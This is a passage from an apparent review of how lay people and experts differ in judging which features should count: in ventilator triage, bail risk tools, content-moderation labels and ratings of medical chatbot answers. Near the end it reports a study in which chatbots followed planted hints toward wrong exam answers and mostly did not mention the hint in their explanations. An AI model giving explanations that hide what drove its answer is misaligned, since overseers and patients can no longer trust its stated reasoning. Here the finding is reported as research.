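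Chan and colleagues describe the BMA guideline as excluding age, but many respondents seem to have named age as a proxy for facts that the guideline allows doctors to consider. When respondents explained why age mattered, 64% of their explanations were medical, such as life expectancy or the chance of recovery. Only 7% explicitly gave a non-medical reason, such as a patient's past contribution to society. The conflict between the public and the profession therefore seems less serious than the 81% suggests.

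The guideline is also less strict about age than that description suggests. Under the BMA's *COVID-19* guidance, triage decisions must not rest solely on age, and a hospital could not lawfully refuse a healthy 75-year-old on that ground. But the guidance lists age, "where clinically relevant", among the factors that predict survival. The BMA's *Statement/briefing about the use of age and/or disability in our guidance* (2020) clarified that age is not in itself a reason to withhold intensive care, but that the effects of age are relevant if they make a patient significantly less likely to survive. The BMA and most of the people who gave medical explanations could therefore agree that survival matters and that age can be evidence about it.

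The second survey supports this reading. In November and December 2020, a different sample of 505 people rated 30 features from −3 (should count strongly against giving the patient a ventilator) to +3 (should count strongly in favour). The list included life expectancy, frailty and the chance of survival as separate items from age. When people could rate these medical facts directly, only 21% thought that being older should count against a patient. The average rating for being older was slightly favourable, at 0.47, compared with 1.30 for a longer life expectancy.

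The change between the surveys has other possible causes. The instructions for the first survey used age as their example of a feature that people might or might not want to consider, which probably made respondents think of it. The person who sorted the answers also counted every mention of age together, whichever age group the respondent wanted to favour. The 81% therefore measures how many people mentioned age, and is only weak evidence of how much weight they would give it. The two surveys also had different respondents, so they cannot show that any individual stopped relying on age when better information was available.

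For some people, age may matter in its own right. Under the fair innings argument, everyone is entitled to a certain length of life, so younger patients should come first even if an older patient has the same prognosis. Chan and colleagues suggest that some of the 21% may have reasoned this way. A survey could identify them by asking respondents to choose between two patients who differ in age but have the same chance of recovery and the same life expectancy. Anyone who still favoured the younger patient would not be using age merely as a proxy for those facts.

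Explaining age as a proxy also leaves open whether age itself reduced survival from COVID-19 or whether older patients died more often because they had other illnesses. Researchers had not established this when the BMA wrote its guidance. If other illnesses explained the whole difference, adding age to a model that already included them would not improve its predictions, but if age had its own effect, removing it would make them worse. Agreeing that survival is the proper standard does not remove the unequal effects either. The BMA accepted that selecting patients by their capacity to benefit quickly would disadvantage older people, but considered it a lawful way to use limited resources in a serious pandemic.

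### Blame, family and social value

Other differences between the public and the guideline are about the purpose of triage. In the second survey, 46% thought that a past violent crime should count against a patient, and this feature had the lowest average rating of all 30 (−0.65). A violent past does not directly affect whether a ventilator will save someone. Better medical evidence would not resolve the disagreement between these respondents and the BMA, which is about whether a hospital may punish or reward patients for their conduct.

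Respondents also distinguished between kinds of crime, and only 21% thought a patient's serious but non-violent crime should count against them. Hardly anyone in the first survey raised criminal history unprompted. Only 24 people wrote that doctors should consider it, and 28 wrote that they should not. The 46% may therefore include people who had never thought about the question before the researchers asked.

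Risk-taking is a less clear case. Of the respondents, 44% thought that catching the virus through needlessly risky activities should count against a patient. This looks like a judgment about blame, but Chan and colleagues point out that some respondents may have taken past risks as a sign that the patient would catch the virus again, which would make risk-taking another proxy. The respondents did not explain their ratings, so it is unclear which reason they had.

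The public and the guideline also differed over a medical criterion. The BMA wanted doctors to give priority to patients likely to benefit, but only 51% of respondents thought a low chance of survival should count against a patient, and 28% thought it should count in the patient's favour. 86% wanted to favour a patient who would die very soon without a ventilator. People who want to help the worst-off first may choose different patients from people who want to save the most lives, even if they agree on every patient's prognosis.

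Most respondents (57%) counted having several dependents in a patient's favour. The BMA, which represents doctors, did not include parents or carers as such, but it accepted that hospitals might have to favour essential workers if the pandemic became severe enough to threaten public services. Although it expected that doctors might have to apply this priority, it thought that the government should decide which workers qualified and that doctors should not have to.

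### Surveyed professionals and written guidelines

Studies that ask both groups the same questions show that a guideline can misrepresent professional opinion. *Health Professional vs Layperson Values and Preferences on Scarce Resource Allocation* (Buhr, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,067 lay people and 478 health professionals in 2020, mostly in California. It scored each person's answers by how closely they matched the University of California's triage policy. Lay people's answers matched slightly better, at 76.8% compared with 74.2% for professionals. Surveying only the public and treating the policy as professional opinion would have made every difference look like a disagreement between the two groups, even though the professionals differed from the policy slightly more.

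Neither professionals nor lay people thought that age or disability should significantly affect who received life support. The two groups differed most clearly on whether to take life support away from one patient to give it to another who was more likely to survive. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 10 (strong agreement), professionals averaged 6.41 and lay people 5.40. Professionals were also more willing to give lower priority to patients who could expect a poor quality of life. But neither group was representative. Most of the lay people had university degrees, and only about a quarter of the professionals were physicians.

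An earlier Swiss study found a larger gap, and on age it ran in the opposite direction to what the British comparison might suggest. Krütli, Rosemann and colleagues (2016), in *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources*, asked 1,267 people, including lay people, general practitioners and medical students, to judge principles for allocating donor organs, hospital beds in an epidemic and replacement joints. General practitioners were more willing than lay people to call it fair to treat the youngest first. Their odds of doing so were 1.7 to 2.9 times as high, depending on the resource, after adjustment for differences such as age and political views. If 30% of lay people called the principle fair, for example, odds 2.9 times as high would mean that about 55% of general practitioners did.

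For donor organs, 83.8% of the lay people thought it fair to treat the sickest first and 69.5% accepted a waiting list. Doctors most often chose prognosis, which 79.7% called fair, though 74.5% also accepted treating the sickest first. *Ethics of allocation of donor organs* describes a similar pattern in Australia, where the public mostly ranked equity highest and professionals mostly ranked making the best use of each organ highest. Krütli and colleagues suggest that doctors favour prognosis because they have the knowledge to estimate it. That knowledge could explain why doctors trust such estimates more, but it does not show that saving the most years of life is the right aim.

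Professionals also disagreed with one another. Medical students were more likely than lay people to think it fair to consider whether patients had caused their own need for an organ, but general practitioners were not. Health professionals other than doctors and medical students generally answered much as lay people did. Only 44.3% of the general practitioners thought it fair to favour people with essential roles when allocating hospital beds, even though several official pandemic plans include this principle.

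### Features in criminal risk prediction

In *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, Grgić-Hlača, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) looked more closely at why people accept or reject a feature in criminal justice. They asked 576 Americans whether it was fair to decide who could be released on bail using ten kinds of information from the questionnaire for COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit a crime. Of the respondents, 196 were crowd workers and 380 came from a panel chosen to resemble the US population.

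Most crowd workers thought it fair to use the current charges (95%) and the defendant's own criminal history (94%). Support fell to 68% for substance abuse, 46% for personality, 30% for the safety of the defendant's neighbourhood and 26% for the criminal history of family and friends. Education and behaviour at school came last, at 21%. More than half of the workers rated five of the ten features unfair. None of the ten directly recorded race or gender, so a developer who removed only race and gender would have kept all five of these features.

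The researchers proposed that such judgments depend on eight properties of a feature, which they drew partly from law and philosophy. Each person rated every feature on each property from 1 to 7, as well as rating its fairness. The researchers then fitted a statistical model to estimate how the odds of a "fair" judgment changed with each additional point on a property, when the other ratings stayed the same:

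| Property | What the person judged | Change in odds per point |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The information is relevant to the decision | × 2.47 |
| Causes the outcome | The feature can cause someone to breach bail | × 1.29 |
| Reliability | Someone can assess the information reliably | × 1.27 |
| Volition | A person can change the feature by choice | × 1.18 |
| Caused by group membership | The feature can result from belonging to a legally protected group | × 1.03 (not significant) |
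| Privacy | The information is private | × 0.95 |
| Causes disparity | Using the feature can harm protected groups | × 0.95 (not significant) |
| Causes a vicious cycle | Using the feature can trap people in worsening circumstances | × 0.84 |

If someone has a 50% chance of calling a feature fair, rating it one point higher for relevance would raise that chance to about 71%, while an extra point for volition would raise it only to about 54%.

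A simple model that used only the eight ratings predicted whether crowd workers would call a feature fair with 88% accuracy, compared with about 57% for always guessing "fair". Because the same formula worked for most individuals, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues concluded that people weigh the properties in similar ways and disagree mainly about which features have them. The workers disagreed most about causes, such as whether a feature leads people to breach bail or results from belonging to a protected group. If the researchers are right, many disputes over whether to allow a feature begin as disagreements about facts, and better data on what causes people to breach bail might resolve some of them.

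This conclusion depends on what people meant by "relevant". Someone who says that school grades are irrelevant to bail may mean that grades do not predict anything, or that a court has no business considering them. The second meaning is a judgment about permission, so it would be expected to predict whether the person called the feature unfair. Because relevance had by far the strongest effect, the disagreement may be less factual than it looks. The properties about causes are easier to test against evidence, but each had a much smaller effect.

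People may also have adjusted their ratings to justify a view they already held. To check for this, the researchers gave the property questions to a separate group without mentioning fairness, and the ratings were very similar. The fairness question itself is therefore unlikely to have distorted the answers, but a general dislike of a feature could still lower a person's ratings of its relevance and reliability as well as its fairness.

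The weak results for discrimination apply only to these ten features, and might have been different if race had been one of them. Members of the representative panel were more likely than crowd workers to call a feature fair. The study did not include judges or lawyers as a separate group. They might weigh the eight properties as the public does but know more about which features are reliable. They might also apply legal rules that exclude a feature however relevant it is. Asking them the same questions would help distinguish these possibilities, because greater knowledge would change their ratings of the properties, while legal rules would change how those ratings relate to fairness.

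### Hypothetical answers and actual decisions

In all these surveys people judged imaginary cases, so their answers may not predict what they would do or accept in practice. Chan and colleagues mention earlier research on organ allocation in which people who had called a feature relevant often declined to choose between two patients who differed only slightly in it. Someone may think that age matters and still refuse to let a gap of three years decide who gets a ventilator. A model that must always rank one patient first would use that mild opinion to make a decision the person would not have made.

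Experts' descriptions of their own reasoning can also be wrong. Snipes and colleagues cite a study in which most white physicians reported no difference in their feelings towards Black and white patients, but psychological tests showed unconscious bias associated with their treatment decisions. A physician who says race is irrelevant may therefore be describing a rule they intend to follow. A model trained on that physician's past decisions could reproduce the bias even though the physician would reject it.

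Opinions can also change when people learn more about the decision. Participants in the British ventilator surveys did not discuss the arguments with anyone, and Buhr and colleagues did not show respondents the policy used to score their answers. Buhr and colleagues cite earlier research in which telling the public about the dilemmas behind such policies made people more likely to accept the policies as legitimate.

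A personal stake can also affect people's views. Tong, Jan and colleagues (2012), in *Patient preferences for the allocation of deceased donor kidneys for transplantation*, held group discussions with 37 Australians who were on dialysis or had received a kidney transplant. Most agreed in principle that younger patients should have priority, because they had experienced less of life. But a few older patients on dialysis said that in reality they would not give up a kidney to a younger person who had waited less time, because they might never be offered another.

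## Annotation studies of harmful posts online

Survey researchers ask people directly which features should count. In content moderation, raters usually label a post as aggressive, hateful or harmless, so researchers have to infer from many labels which features each group relied on.

### Hand gestures and joints in Chicago

The Chicago study mentioned earlier, *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations* (Patton, Blandfort and colleagues, 2019), is the most detailed comparison of this kind. The researchers wanted to build a system to detect aggression and grief in posts by gang-involved young people. Four raters labelled 1,851 tweets with images, from 173 users, for aggression, loss and substance use.

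Two of the raters were Black Chicagoans recommended by a local violence prevention organisation. One was a community member in his early twenties, and the other was an outreach worker in her late twenties. The team hired them as domain experts because they knew the local language and gang activity. It required no formal qualifications and gave them no definition of aggression because it wanted to learn theirs. The other two raters were master's students in social work, one Black and one white, whose professional experience included community work with young people of colour. They would have been the experts if the team had defined expertise by credentials. They received training on the area's history and gang rivalries, spent a week observing the accounts of 20 users, and practised on 100 posts with feedback.

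| Share of tweets given each label | Student 1 | Student 2 | Local expert 1 | Local expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 2.9% | 4.8% | 13.4% | 20.3% |
| Loss | 15.9% | 15.3% | 18.6% | 11.8% |
| Substance use | 11.7% | 17.2% | 12.6% | 12.3% |

The groups differed far more over aggression than over the other two labels. When the researchers merged each pair's labels, the pairs conflicted over aggression on 19% of the tweets. In 95% of those conflicts, the local experts saw aggression and the students did not.

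To find out which features explained the conflicts, the researchers marked nine kinds of visual content in every image, such as handguns, hand gestures, joints and tattoos, and listed the 500 most common words and emojis. They checked whether the two groups conflicted more often when a feature was present. Hand gestures appeared in 572 of the tweets, and the groups conflicted over aggression on about 42% of these. The published figures imply that the conflict rate on all the other tweets was only about 9%, and that nearly 70% of the conflicts involved an image with a hand gesture. Handguns raised the conflict rate by a similar amount but appeared in only 164 tweets.

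Interviews with the local experts help explain the pattern. The experts recognised gestures as the signs of particular gangs and distinguished "throwing up" a sign, which signals affiliation, from "throwing down" a sign, which signals disrespect for that gang. They also saw other things the students had missed. One expert labelled a photograph as loss because it showed a type of handmade card that people send from prison. Both experts recognised the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed.

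The two students disagreed mostly over handguns. Hand gestures did not make them disagree, and neither student was significantly more likely to see aggression in a tweet that contained one. A developer looking only at their labels would have concluded that guns were the difficult feature and that gestures did not matter. Hiring more students with the same training would probably have strengthened that conclusion, since they would have missed the same signs. The local experts disagreed with each other on about 29% of the tweets that contained a gesture, so knowing that a gesture could be a threat was not enough to tell whether a particular gesture was one.

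Joints had the opposite effect. The groups disagreed about substance use on about 25% of the 185 tweets that showed a joint, compared with 6% of all tweets, and the students applied the label in about 95% of those disagreements. The study does not establish why. The local experts may have considered a joint too ordinary to record, or thought a picture of one was weak evidence of use. The members of each pair also disagreed with each other about joints, which suggests that the label itself was unclear.

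### The cost of a miss and the lack of a true label

The gap may have causes besides knowledge. Patton and colleagues suggest that missing a sign of aggression would be a minor inconvenience for a student, but could lead to the death of someone the local experts know. The students may also have been reluctant to apply a label that reinforces stereotypes about young Black people.

The effect of such stakes on labels is easy to calculate. Suppose a rater thinks that a post has a probability p of being a real threat, that missing a threat has a cost M, and that a false alarm has a cost F. Flagging the post is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as:

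p > F / (F + M)

A rater who considers missing a threat as bad as flagging a harmless post should flag posts that are more than 50% likely to be threats. A rater who considers missing a threat nine times as bad should flag any post above 10%. If both think a post is 30% likely to be a threat, they will label it differently even though they agree about what it means, and training them in local gang signs would not resolve the disagreement.

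The local experts in the Chicago study most likely both recognised more threats than the students and needed less certainty before flagging them, but the study cannot separate the two effects. Different stakes alone do not explain the results. If the students had only demanded stronger evidence, they should still have applied the aggression label somewhat more often when an image contained a gesture, and there was no clear sign that they did. The interviews also show that the experts had specific knowledge of what the signs meant.

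False alarms mostly harm the people in the photographs, who had no part in the labelling. Patton and colleagues cite a case in New York in which misread gestures on Facebook led to the arrest of more than 100 young Black men, some of whom had nothing to do with the crime. The right balance between false alarms and missed posts depends on what happens after a post is flagged. More false alarms are acceptable when the system alerts an outreach worker than when it alerts the police.

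The researchers doubt that the tweets have a single correct label, and they did not try to establish which group was right. Some of the underlying questions have answers, such as whether a hand position is a particular gang's sign. Whether a photograph of that sign counts as aggression depends on the definition of aggression, which the team had asked the local experts to supply. Tracking which users later became involved in violence would show which labels better predicted it, but a post can be a threat even if nobody acts on it.

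The comparison also has practical weaknesses. Each group had only two people, and the two groups had different instructions. The students learned to look for alternative meanings, while the local experts worked quickly and by instinct, finishing the whole set within about 48 hours of receiving it. The experts admitted in the interviews that they had sometimes selected the wrong label by accident.

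### Activists and crowd workers

Domain experts sometimes flag fewer posts than other raters, although they flagged more in Chicago. In *Are You a Racist or Am I Seeing Things?*, Waseem (2016) asked feminist and anti-racism activists to label 6,909 tweets as racist, sexist, both or neither. Workers from the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower, whom Waseem did not select for knowledge of the subject, then labelled the same tweets. The activists labelled about 15% of the tweets as hate speech, compared with about 26% for the crowd workers by majority vote. The difference was proportionally largest for racism, which the activists saw in 1.4% of tweets and the crowd in 5.8%.

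Waseem measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two sets of labels match no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they match perfectly. Kappa between the activists and the crowd's majority verdict was 0.34, but it rose to 0.70 on the tweets where the crowd workers were unanimous. Waseem therefore proposed that activists concentrate on the tweets that divide the crowd. This would save a lot of expert time, but it depends on lay overseers disagreeing with one another when they miss something, which the Chicago students did not do with hand gestures.

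Waseem also trained classifiers on each group's labels, using one type of feature at a time. With the activists' labels, the words of the tweet worked best, with an F1 score of about 91.6 out of 100, while an estimate of the tweeter's gender reached only 81.3. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's labels that are right with the share of relevant cases it finds.) With the crowd's labels, both features scored about 86.4. Crowd labels could lead a developer to build a model that relies on who seems to be writing, which many people would consider an illegitimate reason. The crowd workers did not necessarily consider gender, since the estimate came from a list of words typical of men and women and may have picked up differences in style.

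The classifiers trained on activist labels scored higher overall, but this is weak evidence that the activists' labels were better. A simple baseline also scored higher on the activists' labels (77.8 compared with 70.8), probably because the activists put more tweets into one category, "neither". The activists could also skip tweets they were unsure about, and the crowd workers never saw those tweets. Waseem treated the activists as a single rater to protect their privacy, so readers can't tell from the study how often they disagreed with each other.

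Crowd workers may agree with experts because they share the experts' outlook. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (Hettiachchi, Holcombe-James and colleagues, 2023) compared 109 crowd workers' labels for tweets about women with labels by two researchers and a specialist in anti-discrimination and media law. When the workers only had to decide whether a tweet was hate speech, those on the political left matched the expert labels 70% of the time, compared with 58% for those in the centre and 63% for those on the right. Workers on the right labelled more tweets as hate speech than those on the left did. Hettiachchi and colleagues measured accuracy by agreement with the expert labels, but acknowledged that these were not ground truth.

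They also interviewed nine other crowd workers, most of whom put the client's instructions ahead of their own opinions because they feared losing their pay. One said that the instructions usually define hate speech and that "you follow the rules" even when you disagree with them. A crowd label may therefore reflect what a worker thinks the client wants, making it poor evidence of which features the public considers legitimate.

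### African American English as a cue

African American English is a dialect spoken by many Black Americans and some other people. Some of its everyday expressions sound rude to people who do not speak it. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, give the example of "I saw his ass yesterday", which means "I saw him yesterday". Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, gave the first version a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%.

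Sap and colleagues examined two large sets of tweets that crowd workers had labelled. They estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary and found that African American English was correlated with the label "offensive" in the first set (0.42) and with "abusive" in the second (0.35). Among tweets that the crowd workers had labelled inoffensive, a classifier trained on the first set flagged 46% of those in African American English as offensive, but only 9% of those in English typical of white users. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of research on moderation, notes that Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found the same kind of bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets.

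The correlation alone does not show that the crowd workers misread the dialect, because the tweets in these datasets might also have differed in content. An experiment gives better evidence. Sap and colleagues asked new crowd workers whether each of 1,351 tweets was offensive to them personally, and whether it could be offensive to anyone. One group received only the text. A second group also saw the tweet's estimated dialect, with a note that dialect can indicate an author's race. The researchers asked a third group to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, these shares of the answers were "yes":

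| Information given to raters | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the rater |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

The average rating for offence to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 with either kind of information, on a scale that counted "maybe" as a half. Only the information about race made a statistically significant difference to ratings for offence to the raters themselves.

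The raters may have changed their ratings because they had misunderstood expressions whose meaning depends on the speaker, and corrected themselves when they learned more. They may also have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility the researchers raise. Three quarters of the raters were white, and the researchers did not ask speakers of the dialect to judge the same tweets, so the study cannot show whether the new ratings were closer to the speakers' own understanding.

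The result also makes it harder to argue that a fair moderator should ignore race, because raters were harsher on tweets in African American English when they did not know the author's likely race. People will disagree about whether to give moderators that information. Someone who wants moderators to judge only the words will see it as unequal treatment, while someone who wants them to understand the words as the author's community does will see it as necessary context.

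Recruiting Black raters may not be enough to change the ratings. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and another 173 to rate 571 posts. Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found posts in African American English. Conservative raters found such posts more offensive in the larger set of posts, and people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call them racist in the smaller set (a correlation of 0.09). When posts expressed prejudice against Black people, raters with higher scores were much less likely to call them racist (−0.57). The researchers encourage platforms to explore alternatives, such as digital juries, to making these decisions alone.

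The problem remains when language models replace crowd workers. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models on pairs of short messages with the same content, one in African American English and one in standard American English. Eighteen of the models were more likely to rate the African American English version as toxic, and the average difference across all 19 was 9 percentage points. Every model was also more likely to describe that version as angry.

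The evidence on reward models is less consistent. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to translate a standard set of comparisons into African American English. The 17 reward models they tested were on average 4 percentage points less accurate at predicting the preferred answer after translation, and all of them scored the translated answers lower than the originals. But on pairs of texts written by people, six models gave significantly lower scores to African American English, nine gave it higher scores, and two showed no clear difference. The models may therefore have been reacting partly to awkward translations. However, the human-written texts were not answers to a question, so they were an unusual input for a reward model.

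### The reasons raters give

Two raters who label a post differently may have noticed different things, or they may have noticed the same thing and judged it differently. Some researchers try to find out which by asking raters to highlight the words that justify their label. In the HateXplain dataset, three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hate speech, offensive or normal. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) analyses the workers' highlights on posts where they had split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

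Workers who chose different labels for these posts highlighted many of the same words. On a scale from 0 (no shared words) to 1 (identical highlights), their overlap averaged 0.59, compared with 0.57 for workers who chose the same label. The difference was not significant. Some pairs highlighted exactly the same words and still chose different labels. These workers seem to have disagreed mainly about how bad a post must be to count as hate speech. The students in Chicago, however, did not treat the gestures as evidence of aggression. Explaining the gestures might have reduced that disagreement, but explaining the words in HateXplain would do little for raters who already agree on which ones matter. With three raters per post, the researchers could not rule out that some of the disagreements were careless errors.

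Developers also use highlights to train models to pay attention to particular words. As Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Disagreeing Rationales*, the usual method keeps only the words that a majority of raters marked, which discards the minority's reasons. They report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. HateXplain's crowd workers scored 0.42 on labels and 0.49 on highlights, while two experts who labelled Portuguese comments about politicians scored 0.75 and 0.62. Expertise may not explain the higher scores, since the experts had only two labels to choose from, which is easier, and worked on different material.

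Lay raters from different backgrounds can also highlight different words when they agree on the label. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) collected labels and highlights from 744 crowd workers in six groups, defined by two age ranges and three ethnic groups (Black, Latino and white). The tasks were to judge whether a review was positive or negative and to answer common-sense questions. One question asked where you would find people standing in a line outside. Two people could both answer "bus depot", with one highlighting "people standing" and the other "a line outside".

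The researchers considered only items on which all six groups had chosen the same label. On the reviews, young Black raters' highlights matched those of the other groups least well. The team then used two techniques to estimate which words had most influenced 16 language models. These words generally matched the highlights of older raters and white raters best. A model that agreed well with a group's labels did not necessarily match its highlights, and larger models predicted the labels better but mostly matched the highlights less well. Checking that a model is equally accurate for every group would therefore not reveal which group's reasoning it resembles. None of these tasks involved hate speech, and the models were much smaller than current chatbots, so the results show that such differences can occur but not how large they are in moderation today.

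The reasons raters give can also depend on what they were thinking about before they started. Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026), in *Activating the Annotator*, asked 104 crowd workers to rate the harm in ambiguous statements about immigration, religion or gender, such as "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable." Each person rated ten statements and explained each rating in at least 50 words. Before they began, 60 workers read about a local controversy and discussed their own experience of the subject with a chatbot. A language model turned each conversation into a short first-person account, which they could reread while they worked. The other 44 went straight to the ratings.

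The researchers analysed 240 explanations from 24 of the participants. Raters who had discussed their experience relied on their own position in 50.8% of explanations, compared with 20.8% for the others. This included personal events, group membership and familiarity with a type of rhetoric. Raters who had discussed their experience relied only on the literal wording in 12.5% of explanations, compared with 40.8% for the others. The difference was greatest among people the researchers had recruited because they lacked direct experience of the topic. These people mentioned some aspect of their lived experience in 48.3% of explanations after the conversation, compared with 10.0% without it. Often the recruitment questions had not covered that aspect, such as class or where they grew up.

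The average harm rating also rose, from 2.78 to 3.12 on a five-point scale, and agreement between raters, already very low, fell further. Munir and colleagues argue that if the conversation had simply taught people which answer the researchers wanted, agreement should have risen. This argument is reasonable for the ratings but weaker for the explanations, because people could have felt encouraged to write about themselves and still disagreed about how harmful the posts were. Two of the 12 participants in the detailed analysis who had talked to the chatbot ended all ten of their explanations with the same sentence.

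The researchers also wrote the statements so that a reader's background would affect the interpretation, so the effect would probably be smaller for ordinary posts. Of the 12 personal accounts they checked, five contained something that the conversation with the chatbot did not support, so some raters may have been drawing on a model's version of their experience. The conversation also seems to have mattered only when raters used it. Raters relied on their own position in 72.7% of explanations that applied a theme from the account to the statement, but in only 30.2% of those with no detectable connection to the account. The lower figure was not significantly different from that of people who had never had the conversation.

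## Experiments comparing lay and expert ratings in medicine, law and science

The Chicago tweets had no agreed correct label, so researchers could not tell which group of raters was mistaken. Questions in medicine, law and science more often have checkable answers. When lay overseers and experts prefer different answers to these questions, researchers can ask whether the lay overseers relied on a bad reason or on a good one that experts overlook. One useful test is whether a rater would stand by the reason after learning which answer was correct. For example, a patient who learned that an answer gave the wrong dose would still want advice they can understand, but would no longer count the answer's confident tone in its favour.

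### Physicians and lay raters on the same chatbot answers

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) had three chatbots (ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) each write short answers to 30 questions from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people ask for medical advice. Five physicians and ten lay people rated all 90 answers on scales from 1 to 5, without knowing which chatbot had written each one.

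Physicians and lay raters answered different questions. Physicians judged the answer's medical accuracy, completeness, logical consistency and potential harm, and whether it conveyed the right urgency. Lay raters judged whether the advice gave clear steps to take (actionability), was easy to understand and seemed trustworthy.

| Average rating | Raters | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
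| Medical accuracy | Physicians | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness | Physicians | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Potential harm (lower is better) | Physicians | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Actionability | Lay | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Ease of understanding | Lay | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |
| Trustworthiness | Lay | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |

Of the three lay ratings, only trustworthiness fits Afolabi and colleagues' description of them as favourable to all three chatbots, with little separation between them. The gap between ChatGPT and Gemini was 0.71 points for actionability, larger than the gap in the physicians' accuracy ratings (0.54). Lay raters put the chatbots in the same order for actionability as the physicians did for accuracy and completeness, but in the reverse order for ease of understanding.

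Lay raters had a legitimate reason to mark ChatGPT down for being harder to understand, because patients cannot act on an answer they cannot follow. Its answers may have been harder to understand because they were more complete. Among ChatGPT's answers, lay raters tended to give lower ratings for ease of understanding to those that physicians considered more accurate and complete (correlations of −0.37 and −0.38). A developer who trained a model only on lay ratings of ease might therefore teach it to leave out things that physicians want patients to know. Nobody asked the physicians how easy the answers were to understand, so they might have agreed with the lay raters.

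The trust ratings are more worrying, because lay raters gave the three chatbots almost the same score even though physicians saw differences in accuracy and potential harm. The lay raters had been told to consider whether an answer sounded reliable and believable. They put more trust in the ChatGPT and Gemini answers that physicians found more logically consistent (correlations of 0.50 and 0.45). But their trust rose clearly with medical accuracy only for Gemini (0.47), and hardly at all for ChatGPT (0.03) or Claude (0.12). These raters may have been able to spot muddled answers but not wrong ones. The evidence for this is thin, because the researchers calculated 45 such correlations from 30 questions per chatbot, and about two would look significant by chance alone.

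The groups were small and unusual. The lay raters were about 25 on average, and all had a degree or were studying for one. Most of the physicians were still in training, and they agreed only moderately with one another. The researchers also limited Claude's answers to 300 tokens (roughly 200 words), which may have lowered its score for completeness.

Raters in the study were not asked which answer they preferred, so the results can't show which chatbot would have won a direct comparison. ChatGPT scored 0.71 points higher than Gemini on actionability and 0.37 points lower on ease. If lay raters considered only these two qualities, they would choose ChatGPT on average unless ease mattered to them about twice as much as actionability.

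Neither group could see what had determined the chatbots' answers, so expertise could help raters judge whether a stated reason was sound, but not whether the chatbot had used it. In a separate test, Afolabi and colleagues added a hint to 100 medical exam questions that named one of the options as correct. When the hint named a wrong option, the chatbots chose it 74% to 85% of the time. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other chatbots' explanations almost never did. When the hint named the right option, nearly every answer was correct and no explanation mentioned the hint. A physician who read one of those explanations would see a correct answer and plausible medical reasoning, but no sign that the hint might have determined the answer.

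### What patients and carers respond to

Larger studies show more clearly what lay raters respond to, although most include no experts for comparison. Jankowski, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Patients prefer ChatGPT to institutional websites for questions on radiation-based imaging exams*, recruited 328 patients in hospital radiology waiting rooms in Switzerland, the United States and Lebanon. Each patient read two answers to one of five common questions about medical radiation, one from an official website, such as a university's or an international agency's, and the other from GPT-3.5, by then an old model. The patients did not know which was which.

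Patients rated their satisfaction at an average of 5.7 for the ChatGPT answers and 4.8 for the website answers, on a scale from 1 to 7. In an earlier study, experts had judged the two sets of answers to be of comparable quality but had criticised ChatGPT's as too long and too complex for patients. The patients, however, rated ChatGPT's answers slightly more understandable. In their comments, they criticised the website answers as superficial 57 times and ChatGPT's as too long only 16 times. In this case the experts had considered clarity on the patients' behalf but misjudged how much detail the patients wanted.

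The ratings for trust are harder to defend:

| Question | Trust in ChatGPT's answer | Trust in the website's answer |
|---|---|---|
| What can radiation from interventional procedures do? | 5.3 | 4.8 |
| Have I had too many scans? | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| How long should I wait to conceive after X-rays? | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Should I stop breastfeeding after a CT scan with iodine contrast? | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| How can radiation treat cancer if it is harmful? | 5.2 | 4.4 |

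The gap was widest for the questions about conception and breastfeeding, on which the website and ChatGPT gave different advice. The website told couples they did not need to wait to conceive after diagnostic X-rays. ChatGPT advised them to consult a professional and mentioned a typical wait of one to three months for women and two to three for men after significant doses. On breastfeeding, the website cited guidelines in which the American College of Radiology considers the contrast agent safe for mother and baby, and left the mother to decide whether to pause for 24 hours. ChatGPT said that doctors typically recommend a short pause.

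Patients' extra trust in ChatGPT was therefore greatest where its advice was more cautious than the official advice. They may have taken caution as a sign of care, which is often reasonable. But if the guidelines are right, a mother who stopped breastfeeding on ChatGPT's advice would gain nothing, and she would probably drop her preference once she knew that. Jankowski and colleagues did not assess accuracy in this study, and fewer than 70 patients rated each question. The answers also differed in length and tone, so the conflicting advice may not explain the gap.

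The effects of length and tone are hard to separate. ChatGPT had its largest advantage in satisfaction on the cancer question, where its answer was nine times as long as the website's. It had almost no advantage on the question about too many scans. The researchers attribute this to the website's more empathetic reply, which directly addressed the patient's worry, but that reply was also nearly as long as ChatGPT's. The order of the answers does not explain the overall preference for ChatGPT. Most patients used paper forms, which put the website's answer first for three questions and ChatGPT's first for the other two. ChatGPT's average was higher on all five.

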